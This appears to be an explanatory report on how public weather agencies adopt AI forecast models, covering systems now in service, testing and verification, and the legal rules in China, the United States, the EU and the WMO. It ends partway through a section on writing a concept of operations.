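# What public agencies need in place before using AI for forecasts and warnings

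## How public forecasts are made and where AI enters

Public forecasting is the prediction of weather, floods and other hazards for a whole population, usually by a government agency at public expense. National weather services do most of it. They publish routine forecasts and issue warnings, which are official messages that a hazard is coming and that people should act. For decades, both have relied on physics-based models, which are computer programs that use physical equations to calculate the future state of the atmosphere. Since 2024, several agencies have also started using AI weather models daily. These models learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and some of their output is now used in official warnings.

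An agency that wants to use AI for forecasts and warnings needs a legal basis, a written statement of the system's purpose, test results, a real-time trial, procedures for the staff on shift, and named people who are accountable for failures. The requirements for each depend on where the AI is used in the forecasting process.

### From observations to a warning

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. Its forecast, like any other, began with observations. Satellites and aircraft measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in and around a hurricane, and weather balloons and radars add more measurements. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, receives about eight terabytes of observations every day, according to its press release *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen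 Wetterdienstes* (2026).

Observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans. Weather centres fill them by combining the measurements with a recent short forecast, a process called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Nearly every forecast model starts from an analysis, so errors in the analysis carry into the forecasts made from it.

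The models then run forward in time. Forecasters call the output "guidance" to distinguish it from the official forecast. Meszaros (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that conventional models at first predicted the storm Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. A model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, correctly predicted from the beginning that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle.

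That track was still only guidance. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center build the official forecast from a blend of proven models, both AI and conventional, and update it every six hours while a hurricane is active. The blend predicted the strength of Isaias better than the DeepMind model alone did. Forecasters also keep the message steady when the models swing from one run to the next, and explain what dangers the track and wind speed will mean for people.

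After the weather service issues a warning, emergency managers decide whether to order an evacuation, and households decide whether to leave. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water, addresses the steps up to the warning in its overview *Artificial intelligence*. It holds human experts responsible for evaluating AI output and interpreting its uncertainty, and it wants national services to remain the authoritative source of public warnings.

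### Where AI enters the chain

AI weather models take an analysis and produce guidance, as physics-based models do, and agencies mostly run them beside the older models. Canada has combined the two in a hybrid system, which Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) described in a background note. The physics-based model runs as usual, but during the calculation the system nudges its large-scale weather patterns towards those predicted by an AI model called GEML. The physics-based model remains free to work out the smaller features that matter for heavy rain and severe storms. The department chose not to use GEML alone because current AI models forecast too few variables for its operational needs and smooth out fine detail.

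Other AI tools correct or extend what the models produce. Many are used for nowcasting, which is forecasting the next few minutes or hours. Fenglei, a Chinese nowcasting system, at first predicted radar echoes but has predicted rainfall amounts directly since an upgrade in December 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). China Daily reports that it already supports forecasters who issue extreme rain warnings. In West Africa, where radars are scarce, a project endorsed by WMO's research programme uses satellite data to make short-term rainfall forecasts. WMO has also run a pilot study on river floods with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. Germany's weather service is working on AI forecasts of road surface temperature for winter driving. Much of this is less mature than the global weather models, and WMO says many nowcasting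 and seasonal applications are still in testing or pilot use.

Language models enter near the end of the forecasting process, where they can draft text, translate warnings or answer questions. The China Meteorological Administration built one such system, Fenghe, and made it open source in July 2026 (*Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off*, 2026). China Daily reported that its developers trained it on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of meteorological data and connected it to live forecasting systems, so that it can advise a driver to avoid a flooded highway during a thunderstorm. A language model can misstate a correct forecast, so the text needs to be checked separately.

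### How an AI weather model produces a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that works with 35 countries, runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its developers trained this model mainly on about 40 years of reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather. In training, the model receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the reanalysis for that time, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

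The model is then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on recent analyses of the kind it will start from when making daily forecasts. For AIFS version 1.1, these analyses ran from January 2016 to January 2023, according to the ECMWF blog post *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026).

Once trained, the model makes a forecast in a short loop. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, described a design with three parts, an encoder, a processor and a decoder:

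1. The system loads the latest analysis and the state of the atmosphere six hours before it, as values of temperature, wind, humidity and so on at points all over the globe and at several heights.
2. The encoder gathers these values onto a coarser internal grid, where each point holds a long list of numbers that summarises the weather around it.
3. The processor passes information between nearby points, layer after layer.
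4. The decoder turns the result back into ordinary weather variables, now valid six hours ahead.
5. The system feeds that output back in as the newest state and starts again.

The trained network f predicts the state of the atmosphere x six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier: x(t + 6 h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6 h)). Running the network forty times produces a ten-day forecast, and each run carries forward the errors of the one before. The network learns its physics from the training data rather than solving the equations of motion, though the developers also impose a few physical limits. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes limits of this kind, which substantially improved the rain forecasts.

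The loop takes little computing time because it has few steps. A physics-based model solves its equations for millions of grid cells and moves forward only a few minutes at a time. An AI model moves forward six hours at a time, and each step is a fixed series of multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. ECMWF slides on the website of MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, list run times of two minutes for the AI model and an hour for the physics-based one.

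AI models also make ensembles easier to run because they need less computing power. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period whose spread shows the uncertainty. According to ECMWF (2025), its 51-member AI ensemble produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a single 16-day AI forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of its conventional counterpart, according to NOAA (2025). Its AI ensemble uses 9% of the computing resources of the conventional ensemble.

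Part of the saving comes from producing less detailed forecasts. At its launch, ECMWF's AI ensemble used a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, and AI models generally produce fewer variables at coarser time steps. The figures also exclude training. Germany is paying for a new supercomputer that will train AI models as well as run conventional ones from 2027. AIFS also starts from an analysis produced by ECMWF's physics-based system, so an agency that ran only the AI model would still depend on that older and more expensive system, even if another organisation paid for it.

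### Systems in service in late 2026

The China Meteorological Administration evaluated Fenglei and a global model, Fengqing, then put both into use nationwide in 2024, according to the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International. ECMWF began operational AI forecasts in February 2025, and three AI systems entered service at NOAA that December, according to the agency's public log of model changes. The second version of ECMWF's AI system, AIFS, added waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). The US National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, also announced an upgrade in *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

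| System | Agency | In service from | What it produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fengqing and Fenglei, v1.0 | China Meteorological Administration | 2024 | Global forecasts; nowcasts | Meteorological Technology International |
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | 25 February 2025 | One global forecast per run | ECMWF |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | 1 July 2025 | 51-member global ensemble | ECMWF |
| AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS, v1.0 | NOAA | 17 December 2025 | Single AI forecast; 31-member AI ensemble; 62-member mixed ensemble | NOAA |
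| AICON | Deutscher Wetterdienst | 2 March 2026 | Global forecast every three hours | Deutscher Wetterdienst |
| AIFS v2 (Single and ENS) | ECMWF | 12 May 2026 | Adds waves and snow cover | ECMWF |
| Hybrid system with GEML | Environment and Climate Change Canada | May 2026 | Physics-based forecast steered by AI | Environment and Climate Change Canada |
| AIGFS v1.1 | NOAA | 27 July 2026 | Upgrade of the single AI forecast | National Weather Service |

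NOAA's HGEFS combines the two kinds of model more simply than Canada does, by pooling 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 AI forecasts. In NOAA's initial tests, the combined set performed better than either half on most measures. AIGFS, NOAA's single AI forecast, predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the conventional model but did worse on intensity. AICON had been running since September 2025, according to the forecast site weather.us, before the transport minister formally launched it.

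China has more systems than the table shows. Fengshun makes forecasts for weeks to seasons ahead, and in December 2025 the China Meteorological Administration released Fengyuan. WMO's *Meteorological AI science model "Fengyuan" of CMA released* (2025) describes Fengyuan as an open-source platform for research and for improving forecast models.

None of these agencies has given up physics-based modelling. Germany's weather service still calls its conventional model, ICON, the heart of its forecasting system. On 3 November 2026 the National Weather Service began using a new regional model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System. It updates hourly on a 3 km grid, and NOAA describes it as a milestone in numerical modelling.

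Private developers release AI weather models on their own schedules. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the company was making its cyclone model open source. Four weeks later, Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reported that the new model was already in Search and Maps. Millions of people may therefore see an AI forecast that no public agency has approved.

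### What "operational" commits an agency to

An operational system runs on schedule with round-the-clock support, and the agency has approved it as a basis for official products. When ECMWF made AIFS operational, it said this meant the forecasts were openly available and supported at all hours. AIFS had already run as a live experiment for more than a year.

The difference between operational and experimental forecasts matters most when something changes. Before the May 2026 upgrade, users of ECMWF's operational forecasts had several months of test data with which to check their own systems, according to *Confirmation*, a notice on ECMWF's user forum. ECMWF had also been running AI models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia, but only as experiments. The blog post announcing the end of these real-time runs is dated 11 May, one day before they stopped. A warning service that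 had come to depend on one of them would have had little basis for complaint, since they were never operational.

An agency needs several kinds of documents and evidence to make such commitments. A concept of operations (CONOPS) describes what a system is for, who uses it, how it fits into existing work and what happens when it fails. The CONOPS for an AI hurricane model might state that forecasters blend its output with that of other models, give it less weight for intensity than for track, and use the blend of the remaining models if a run is missing. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is narrower and gives staff written steps for a routine task or a foreseeable fault. For example, an SOP might list what the night-shift forecaster should do, and whom to call, if the AI run has not arrived an hour before the next forecast is due.

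Verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. NOAA published early test results when it launched its AI systems, but it added the systems to its standing verification system only on 17 June 2026, exactly six months after the launch (National Weather Service, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026).

Validation requires evidence that a system is fit for its stated use. Canada ran its hybrid system for over a year, compared it systematically with the system then in service, and had meteorologists watch how it handled temperature, precipitation and storms across the country. Good verification scores are not enough, because a system can be fit for one use and not another. NOAA's own results showed that the first version of AIGFS predicted hurricane tracks well but hurricane strength poorly.

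Accountability means that a named person approves the system and answers for its results. The notice of the AIGFS upgrade came from David Michaud, director of the National Weather Service's Central Operations. Naming an official is a start, but outsiders can't tell from the name who weighed the test results or who would answer for a missed storm.

### Why old approval habits need changing

Agencies have approved new versions of physics-based models for decades. Moving a new version from research to operations usually takes about a year, according to *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). The process works partly because staff can often trace a fault to a specific part of the model. For example, ECMWF's physics-based model tended to keep heavy rain in one place. To reduce this problem, ECMWF scientists revised the parts of the model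 that represent convection and cloud in the May 2026 upgrade.

AI models rarely allow that kind of repair. "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong," the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told Meszaros. Approval therefore has to depend less on explanation and more on performance over many cases, including the kinds in which the agency would issue a warning.

That same ECMWF upgrade demonstrated the problem. Before it went live, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested how it would affect the AI models that start from ECMWF's analysis. They ran the models from both the old and new analyses for 21 January to 20 March 2026 and compared the errors. With the new analysis, the physics-based model's forecasts improved, while those of two AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, hardly changed. Forecasts from GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS v1.1 got worse, although the models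 themselves were unchanged. The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned, which makes a model more accurate but also more dependent on the particular analysis it was trained on. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecast lower temperatures over north-eastern Europe and Russia than it had from the old analysis. The team could say only that a change in the treatment of sea ice might explain this.

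ECMWF handled this by including prototype data from the new system when it fine-tuned AIFS v2, and it told other organisations that use its analysis to expect similar effects. An agency's approval of an AI model therefore holds only for the analysis it tested the model with, and another organisation may control that analysis.

AI models are also updated more often than conventional ones. Lowry spoke of AI updates in months or even weeks, while conventional models get one a year at best. Public agencies have been somewhat slower. AIGFS went from version 1.0 to 1.1 in seven months, and AIFS took nearly 15 months to reach version 2. Dueben and colleagues also see gains in global accuracy starting to slow. Even so, if approving the first version of AIGFS had taken a year, its replacement would already have been running by the time it was approved.

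Finally, an agency can now run a model it did not build. NOAA made AIGFS by fine-tuning GraphCast on its own data, as the model's developers explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). Canada's GEML also builds on GraphCast. Both agencies did substantial work of their own, but neither made the original design choices. Because the two models share an origin, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between models with separate origins. Smaller services can instead run a finished model from elsewhere. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, forecasters produce their own forecasts with Bris, a model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, using software that ECMWF packaged for local use. They compare the results with their existing forecasts to judge whether the model is accurate enough to help with early warnings.

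## Finding out which rules apply

An agency's power to warn the public comes from its own country's law, whoever built the model it uses. Malawi's forecasters, for example, can run Bris, a borrowed model, on their own computers, but they get their power to issue warnings from Malawian law. An agency should therefore first establish who may warn the public about the hazard and which AI rules will apply to its intended use.

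The agency can set out its findings in a legal note of two or three pages. The note should name the hazard, the law on warnings about it, and the office that may issue them. It should then describe the intended use in one sentence, because the same software can fall under different rules depending on how people use it. In the United States, for example, an agency whose forecasters consult a model before they write a flood warning has very different duties from one that sends the model's output straight to residents' phones. The note should also record how the agency classified the use under AI rules, who made that decision and why, and when the agency will review it.

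### Who may issue a warning

Legal authority to issue warnings often depends on the hazard. In Germany, a federal law makes Deutscher Wetterdienst responsible for official weather warnings, while the states run the flood warning centres. A weather service that builds a good AI flood model may have to leave flood warnings to another office.

Countries also differ in how far they exclude everyone else from issuing forecasts and warnings. Article 22 of China's Meteorology Law allows only the stations of the state meteorological authorities to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings. The national legislature passed the law in 1999 and revised it for the third time in November 2016, according to the Chinese text of the law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国气象法（2016年修订）* (2016).

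Under a separate Chinese rule for the media, anyone who passes on a forecast must use the latest one from the local official station, name the station and the time of issue, and leave the content and conclusions unchanged. Xinyang Municipal Government's *《公众气象服务规范》信阳市地方标准编制说明* (2025), a note explaining a proposed local standard for weather services, reports that some social media accounts post unverified forecasts with no source or time to attract attention. China's Hydrology Regulations leave public forecasts of river floods to the flood-control and water authorities.

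US law gives the federal government the job of issuing storm warnings and flood signals, but private forecasters may publish their own. However, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish a counterfeit warning as if a government agency had issued it. A private AI service can therefore tell its American users that a tornado is coming, as long as it does not pretend to be the National Weather Service. In China, a company that sent the public the same message would break Article 22 unless it was passing on an official warning.

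### What binds internationally and what is advice

Article 22 is a strict national version of what meteorologists call the single-voice principle. One official source issues the warnings for a given hazard and place, so that people do not receive contradictory instructions in an emergency. The principle still allows a weather service to consult any number of models before it issues a warning.

Pan (2025), an official of the China Meteorological Administration, argued in the presentation *AI + Meteorology* that AI makes the principle of a single official voice harder to keep, because many more organisations can now produce a credible forecast. Pan feared fragmented or exaggerated messages and decisions for which nobody is accountable. A drawback of the principle is that the public has no official second opinion when the official service is wrong, which makes the quality of that service's own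 testing more important.

In October 2025, member countries of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) approved several measures on AI and warnings, which differ in legal force, at an extraordinary session of their governing Congress. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), these were new technical regulations on early warning services, a resolution to bring AI into the global forecasting network, and a call for cooperation on AI.

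The technical regulations are the most binding of WMO's rules. They use "shall" for practices that members must follow and "should" for those WMO recommends. But Article 9 of the WMO Convention only obliges members to do their utmost to carry out the decisions of the WMO Congress, and a government that cannot meet a technical requirement must tell the Secretary-General why. WMO cannot fine a member or overrule its law. The new regulations are intended to help countries write the authoritative role of their national services into law, so an agency still has to find the statute that applies to it. A WMO regulation does not by itself stop a company from issuing warnings.

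Another set of duties applies to forecasting centres that serve other countries. The WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS) is a worldwide network of such centres, and its manual, WMO-No. 485, forms part of the technical regulations. A centre that WMO has designated for global weather prediction must:

- produce global analyses and forecasts
- share a set list of products with other members
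- calculate verification scores by a common method and send them to a lead centre
- keep a public description of its forecasting system up to date.

A designated centre that replaced its physics-based model with an AI model would still have to provide the same products and scores, so it would need to check that the AI model produces every variable on the list. A national service that only receives the forecasts does not have these duties, but it can use the published scores and system descriptions to help decide whether to trust a model. The October Congress also agreed to develop a new WIPPS strategy that includes AI, so the requirements are likely to change.

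The call for cooperation is advice. WMO's *The WMO Call on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning is out!* (2025) describes it as an invitation to the public, private and academic sectors. The call supports open data and open-source tools, calls for ethical frameworks, and emphasizes the role of national services as the single official voice. Its statement that AI "must complement, not replace" established methods sounds like a prohibition, but the call gives nobody the power to stop a country from retiring its physics-based model.

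In its resolution on the forecasting network, Congress recognised that AI systems still have considerable difficulty with local high-impact weather and hydrological processes such as river flow. It said these problems needed work, tests and demonstrations before operational use. International standards may eventually make such tests more uniform. WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026) says that WMO is a founding member of an initiative on AI and natural hazards, led by the International Telecommunication Union, that is helping to develop these standards.

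### China's rules for AI weather services

China has gone furthest in writing AI rules specifically for meteorology. On 23 April 2025, the China Meteorological Administration and the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services, which took effect on 1 June. The meteorological administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) calls them the first legal standard of their kind in any WMO member.

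Pan described the main duties of service providers:

1. An organisation that provides weather information files its details with the provincial meteorological authority.
2. It obtains weather data through legal channels, with labels that state the source and any limits on use.
3. It files its algorithms and completes security assessments under China's general AI rules.
4. It labels AI-generated weather products so that users can trace where they came from.
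5. It passes on the official forecasts and warnings that Article 22 reserves to the state's stations.

The Measures also require technical safeguards and a formal complaints channel, according to MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025). The law firm Akin's *China's Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services* (2025) also lists a requirement to review information before its release. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45* says that the national meteorological authority supervises AI weather services nationwide and that the internet regulator handles related administrative work.

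Supervision varies with risk. Pan gave disaster forecasting as an example of a high-risk use that requires strict compliance, and tourism weather apps as an example of a low-risk use with lighter supervision. An app that tells farmers when a river may flood their fields falls between the two, so its developer would have to ask the supervising authority which rules apply. In both of Pan's examples, the risk level depends on the subject of the forecast, so having a forecaster review a storm model's output would not necessarily move the model into a lower tier.

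The third duty, on algorithms, brings a provider under China's general AI rules. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains the procedure. An online service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch if it uses recommendation algorithms, and must include a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. A generative AI service of this kind also needs a security assessment, and the provincial internet regulator passes its filing to the national one. A service that only connects to a model someone else has already filed goes through a separate registration.

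The Measures are meant to promote AI as well as control it. They direct the meteorological authorities to build a shared database, develop computing capacity and run pilot applications. Pan's account covers the design of the rules and gives no examples of enforcement, so it offers little evidence of whether they have made forecasts safer. Pan also said China was still exploring how to govern AI in meteorology.

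### The United States: a general test for high-impact AI

US federal agencies work under a general AI policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. OMB's director issued the policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses.

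A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Effects on human health, public safety and critical infrastructure all count. The definition can apply with or without human oversight. But AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it.

Whether an AI model counts as a principal basis for a weather service's warnings depends on how forecasters use it. Hurricane forecasters who blend many models, as they did for Isaias, can reasonably argue that no single AI model does. The argument is much weaker if the night shift nearly always issues the AI forecast unchanged. An agency can check this by comparing several months of its official forecasts with the AI guidance and counting how often the two differ.

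M-25-21 also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for their actions. The list includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services and critical infrastructure. It covers translation only when a response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision, so an AI translation of a public warning may fall outside it. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

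Seven minimum practices apply to high-impact uses:

1. *Testing before use.* Tests must reflect the results that the agency expects in the real world, and a plan must cover the risks. An agency without access to a supplier's model can query it and study the answers, or give the supplier test data. For a flood model, that could mean running it on past floods.
2. *An impact assessment.* The agency compares the system with its existing process and documents the data, costs, possible harms and schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system comments on the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it.
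3. *Continuing monitoring.* Staff look for declining performance, changes to the system and changes in the data it receives. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade was a change in data of this kind, since it made some AI models worse without altering them.
4. *Training for operators.* The training recurs and deals with the particular system. A general course on AI would not be enough for forecasters on shift.
5. *Human oversight and accountability.* The amount must suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum accepts that a safety mechanism may sometimes have to act before anyone can approve it.
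6. *Remedies or appeals.* People affected by an AI-enabled decision should have timely human review where appropriate. This practice is designed for decisions about individuals, such as benefits. Nobody can usefully appeal a flood alert while the water is rising, though an agency could review complaints afterwards.
7. *Feedback.* Users and the public can comment where appropriate. For warnings, the most useful comments may come from the emergency managers who act on them.

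An agency that cannot meet the practices must safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. A real-time trial whose output never reaches the public could qualify. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Each waiver must be recertified every year.

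Agencies had to put the practices in place by April 2026. Whether a use counts as high-impact can depend on whether the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. The government's 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses of AI, and agencies classed 12% of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies first presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many of these agencies had argued that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision, a definition Wirtschafter considered "extremely narrow".

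Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, preferred to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer, but forecasters consult many models, and weather services would need the full set of safeguards for each AI model among them, even one that rarely changed a forecast.

NOAA must also follow the rules of its parent, the Commerce Department. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025) describes a department policy that requires the chief information officer to approve every AI system before anyone develops, buys or deploys it. Each use also needs an entry in a central inventory, with a risk classification. The department can withdraw a system's authority to operate and shut it down immediately. A weather service under such a policy needs a fallback before it relies on a model, because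 a sudden shutdown in hurricane season could be dangerous.

As of September 2025, the department had no definition of high-impact AI of its own and was considering adding criteria to OMB's. *AI Strategy Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025) gave forecasting little prominence and featured a government-wide generative AI platform and a chatbot that helps users of a boundary survey. Whether a forecasting model counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on OMB's test. MeriTalk reported that NOAA presented its December 2025 models as faster and more accurate guidance for forecasters. That description suggests the models are not high-impact, but how much forecasters actually rely on them matters more than how NOAA describes them.

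Anyone looking up these rules now has to deal with a change of name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The U.S. Department of Commerce now calls its list of AI uses the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*. OMB policy can also change quickly. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was only about a year old. An agency should confirm which version is in force on the day it signs its legal note.

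### The European Union: a list without forecasting

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list does not include weather forecasting or public warning.

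Two entries come close to covering forecasts and warnings. One covers AI that dispatches emergency services or decides which calls they answer first. It would not cover a flood model that only predicts water levels, but it probably would cover a system that used the prediction to send out fire crews. The other covers safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. Germany's planned AI forecasts of road temperature would not fall under this entry if they only informed drivers, but they might if the road authority connected them to a system that closed icy roads automatically.

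Some machine learning in forecasting may not count as AI under the Act. In guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission excluded certain systems that use machine learning only to speed up established physics-based calculations. Its examples included approximations of cloud processes in weather models. That description does not fit a complete AI weather model such as AIFS, which learns the whole forecast from data.

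The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses. The duties for uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and this date applies to a forecasting system connected to emergency dispatch or road control. The duties for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws start on 2 August 2028.

Transparency duties also apply to AI systems that are not on the high-risk list. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. A body that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

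The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that pose a comparable risk, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add forecasting only if it fit into one of them, such as critical infrastructure. Otherwise, the EU would have to amend the Act.

### Three uses under three sets of rules

A public agency might consider using the same AI flood model in three ways. Forecasters could consult it as guidance, a chatbot could use it to answer questions from the public, or software could send its alerts to phones without human review.

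| Use | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for forecasters | Probably strict supervision, because the subject is disasters | High-impact if it is a principal basis for warnings | Not on the high-risk list |
| Public weather chatbot | Filing, security assessment and labels; official warnings stay unchanged | Depends on what advice it gives | Users must know that it is AI |
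| Flood alert without human review | Only the authorised body may issue it; strict supervision | High-impact, so the seven practices apply | Not on the high-risk list unless it also controls a listed function |

The guidance model raises few questions about who may issue warnings, because the authorised office still issues all of them. The AI rules are less clear. Pan described the Chinese duties as applying to providers, so a state weather station that built its own model should check whether it counts as a provider. To classify the model, a US agency would need evidence of how forecasters use the guidance, and a classification made at launch could become wrong as forecasters came to trust the guidance more. An EU agency would not have the duties that apply to high-risk systems, but it would still need to test the model for its own purposes.

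The chatbot's wording is a legal problem because a language model normally paraphrases, and China's rule on spreading forecasts forbids changes to their content or conclusions. The safest design would show the official warning word for word, with the station's name and the time, and let the chatbot write only the surrounding text. In the United States, advice about an umbrella would hardly be high-impact, but advice on whether to drive through a flooded area might be, because a driver could act on it directly. The EU Act would require the agency to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI system.

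The rules differ most for the automatic flood alert. Under M-25-21 it is almost certainly high-impact, because the model's output is the only basis for an action that affects public safety. The memorandum would still allow it if the agency could justify the lack of human approval and had a suitable fail-safe. In China, the main obstacle for most organisations would be that they have no authority to issue warnings. The EU Act treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk, but not software that issues evacuation warnings. If the alert contained AI-written text, the agency would have to disclose that because nobody had reviewed it. This duty might not apply to an alert built from a fixed template.

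None of this decides who pays when an alert fails. Courts usually answer that under other laws.

### Sector rules or general rules

The gap in the EU list is a good argument for rules written specifically for forecasting. The Act concentrates on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan. A flood that the forecast misses harms many people at once, even though no one has made a decision about any one of them, so general AI rules can easily leave it out. The sixth American practice, on appeals, was also designed for decisions about individuals and fits warnings badly.

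Rules for one sector can also draw on that sector's expertise. China's Measures cover the source of weather data and link AI products to the existing law on who may issue warnings. Weather services already share methods for verifying forecasts, so a sector rule could require tests on rare, severe events. But the published accounts of the Measures do not mention a minimum level of forecast accuracy. The Measures regulate who provides a service and how, which is useful but does not show that the forecasts are good.

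General rules are practical because they apply as soon as an agency starts using AI, without waiting for a legislature to consider weather, epidemics and earthquakes separately. A single set of rules also suits an emergency agency that handles several hazards. The American practices weren't written for floods, but they cover a flood alert reasonably well and require an independent reviewer and a signature. China still depends on general rules for algorithm filing and security assessment, so its providers have to follow both general and hazard-specific rules.

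The United States may still pass a law on NOAA's use of AI. A Senate committee reported out a bill, *S. 1378* (2025), in October 2025. Its stated purpose is to enhance the use of AI in weather forecasting, and a sector law can promote a technology in this way without adding many safeguards.

On balance, the better arrangement is a general AI policy that defines safety risks broadly, combined with a specific law on who may issue warnings. The policy supplies the procedure, and the law keeps authority clear when private companies can also make good forecasts. Sector rules are worth adding where the general rules have a known gap, as in the EU. An agency there can close the gap by treating any automatic warning as high-risk in its own procedures. The first five American practices and the feedback from emergency managers would give it a workable starting list.

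## Writing the concept of operations

The legal note describes the intended use in one sentence. The concept of operations, or CONOPS, expands that sentence into a document that forecasters, engineers and managers can all check. An agency should write it before choosing a model. Testers need it to know which forecasts matter most, and the people who write procedures need it to know which failures to plan for.

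### An idea from systems engineering

The concept of operations (CONOPS) comes from systems engineering, the discipline of planning a large technical project as a whole. R. J. Lano first documented the approach in 1980 at TRW, an American defence and space contractor. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998) later published a standard outline in its guide 1362, which began as a master's thesis in 1993.

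The guide calls for a document in the users' own language, which a forecaster should be able to check without technical knowledge beyond the job. Users may state a need without giving a number. For example, forecasters can ask for a "highly reliable" rainfall model and explain why, and the buyer or developer later turns that into a figure to test. Ideally, the users write the document. If a consultant or the developer writes it, user representatives should review, revise and approve it.

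IEEE has since replaced the guide with a joint international standard, number 29148. Its second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), uses the terms differently. It uses "concept of operations" for a broad outline of how a whole organisation intends to work, and "operational concept" for a description of a specific system from the viewpoint of its users and operators. An agency describing one AI model should therefore use Annex A, on the operational concept, even though Annex B, on the concept of operations, has the more familiar name.

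### What the document covers

A concept of operations for a forecasting system needs nine parts: the problem, the users and their decisions, current practice, proposed practice, inputs, operating limits, staffing, fallback, and conditions for withdrawal. The IEEE outline has a place for all of them except conditions for withdrawal.

The problem should be one that would exist even if AI did not, such as "District officers need twelve hours to evacuate the flood plain and our warnings give them six," rather than "We do not yet use AI." The first statement also suggests how to tell whether a new system has helped.

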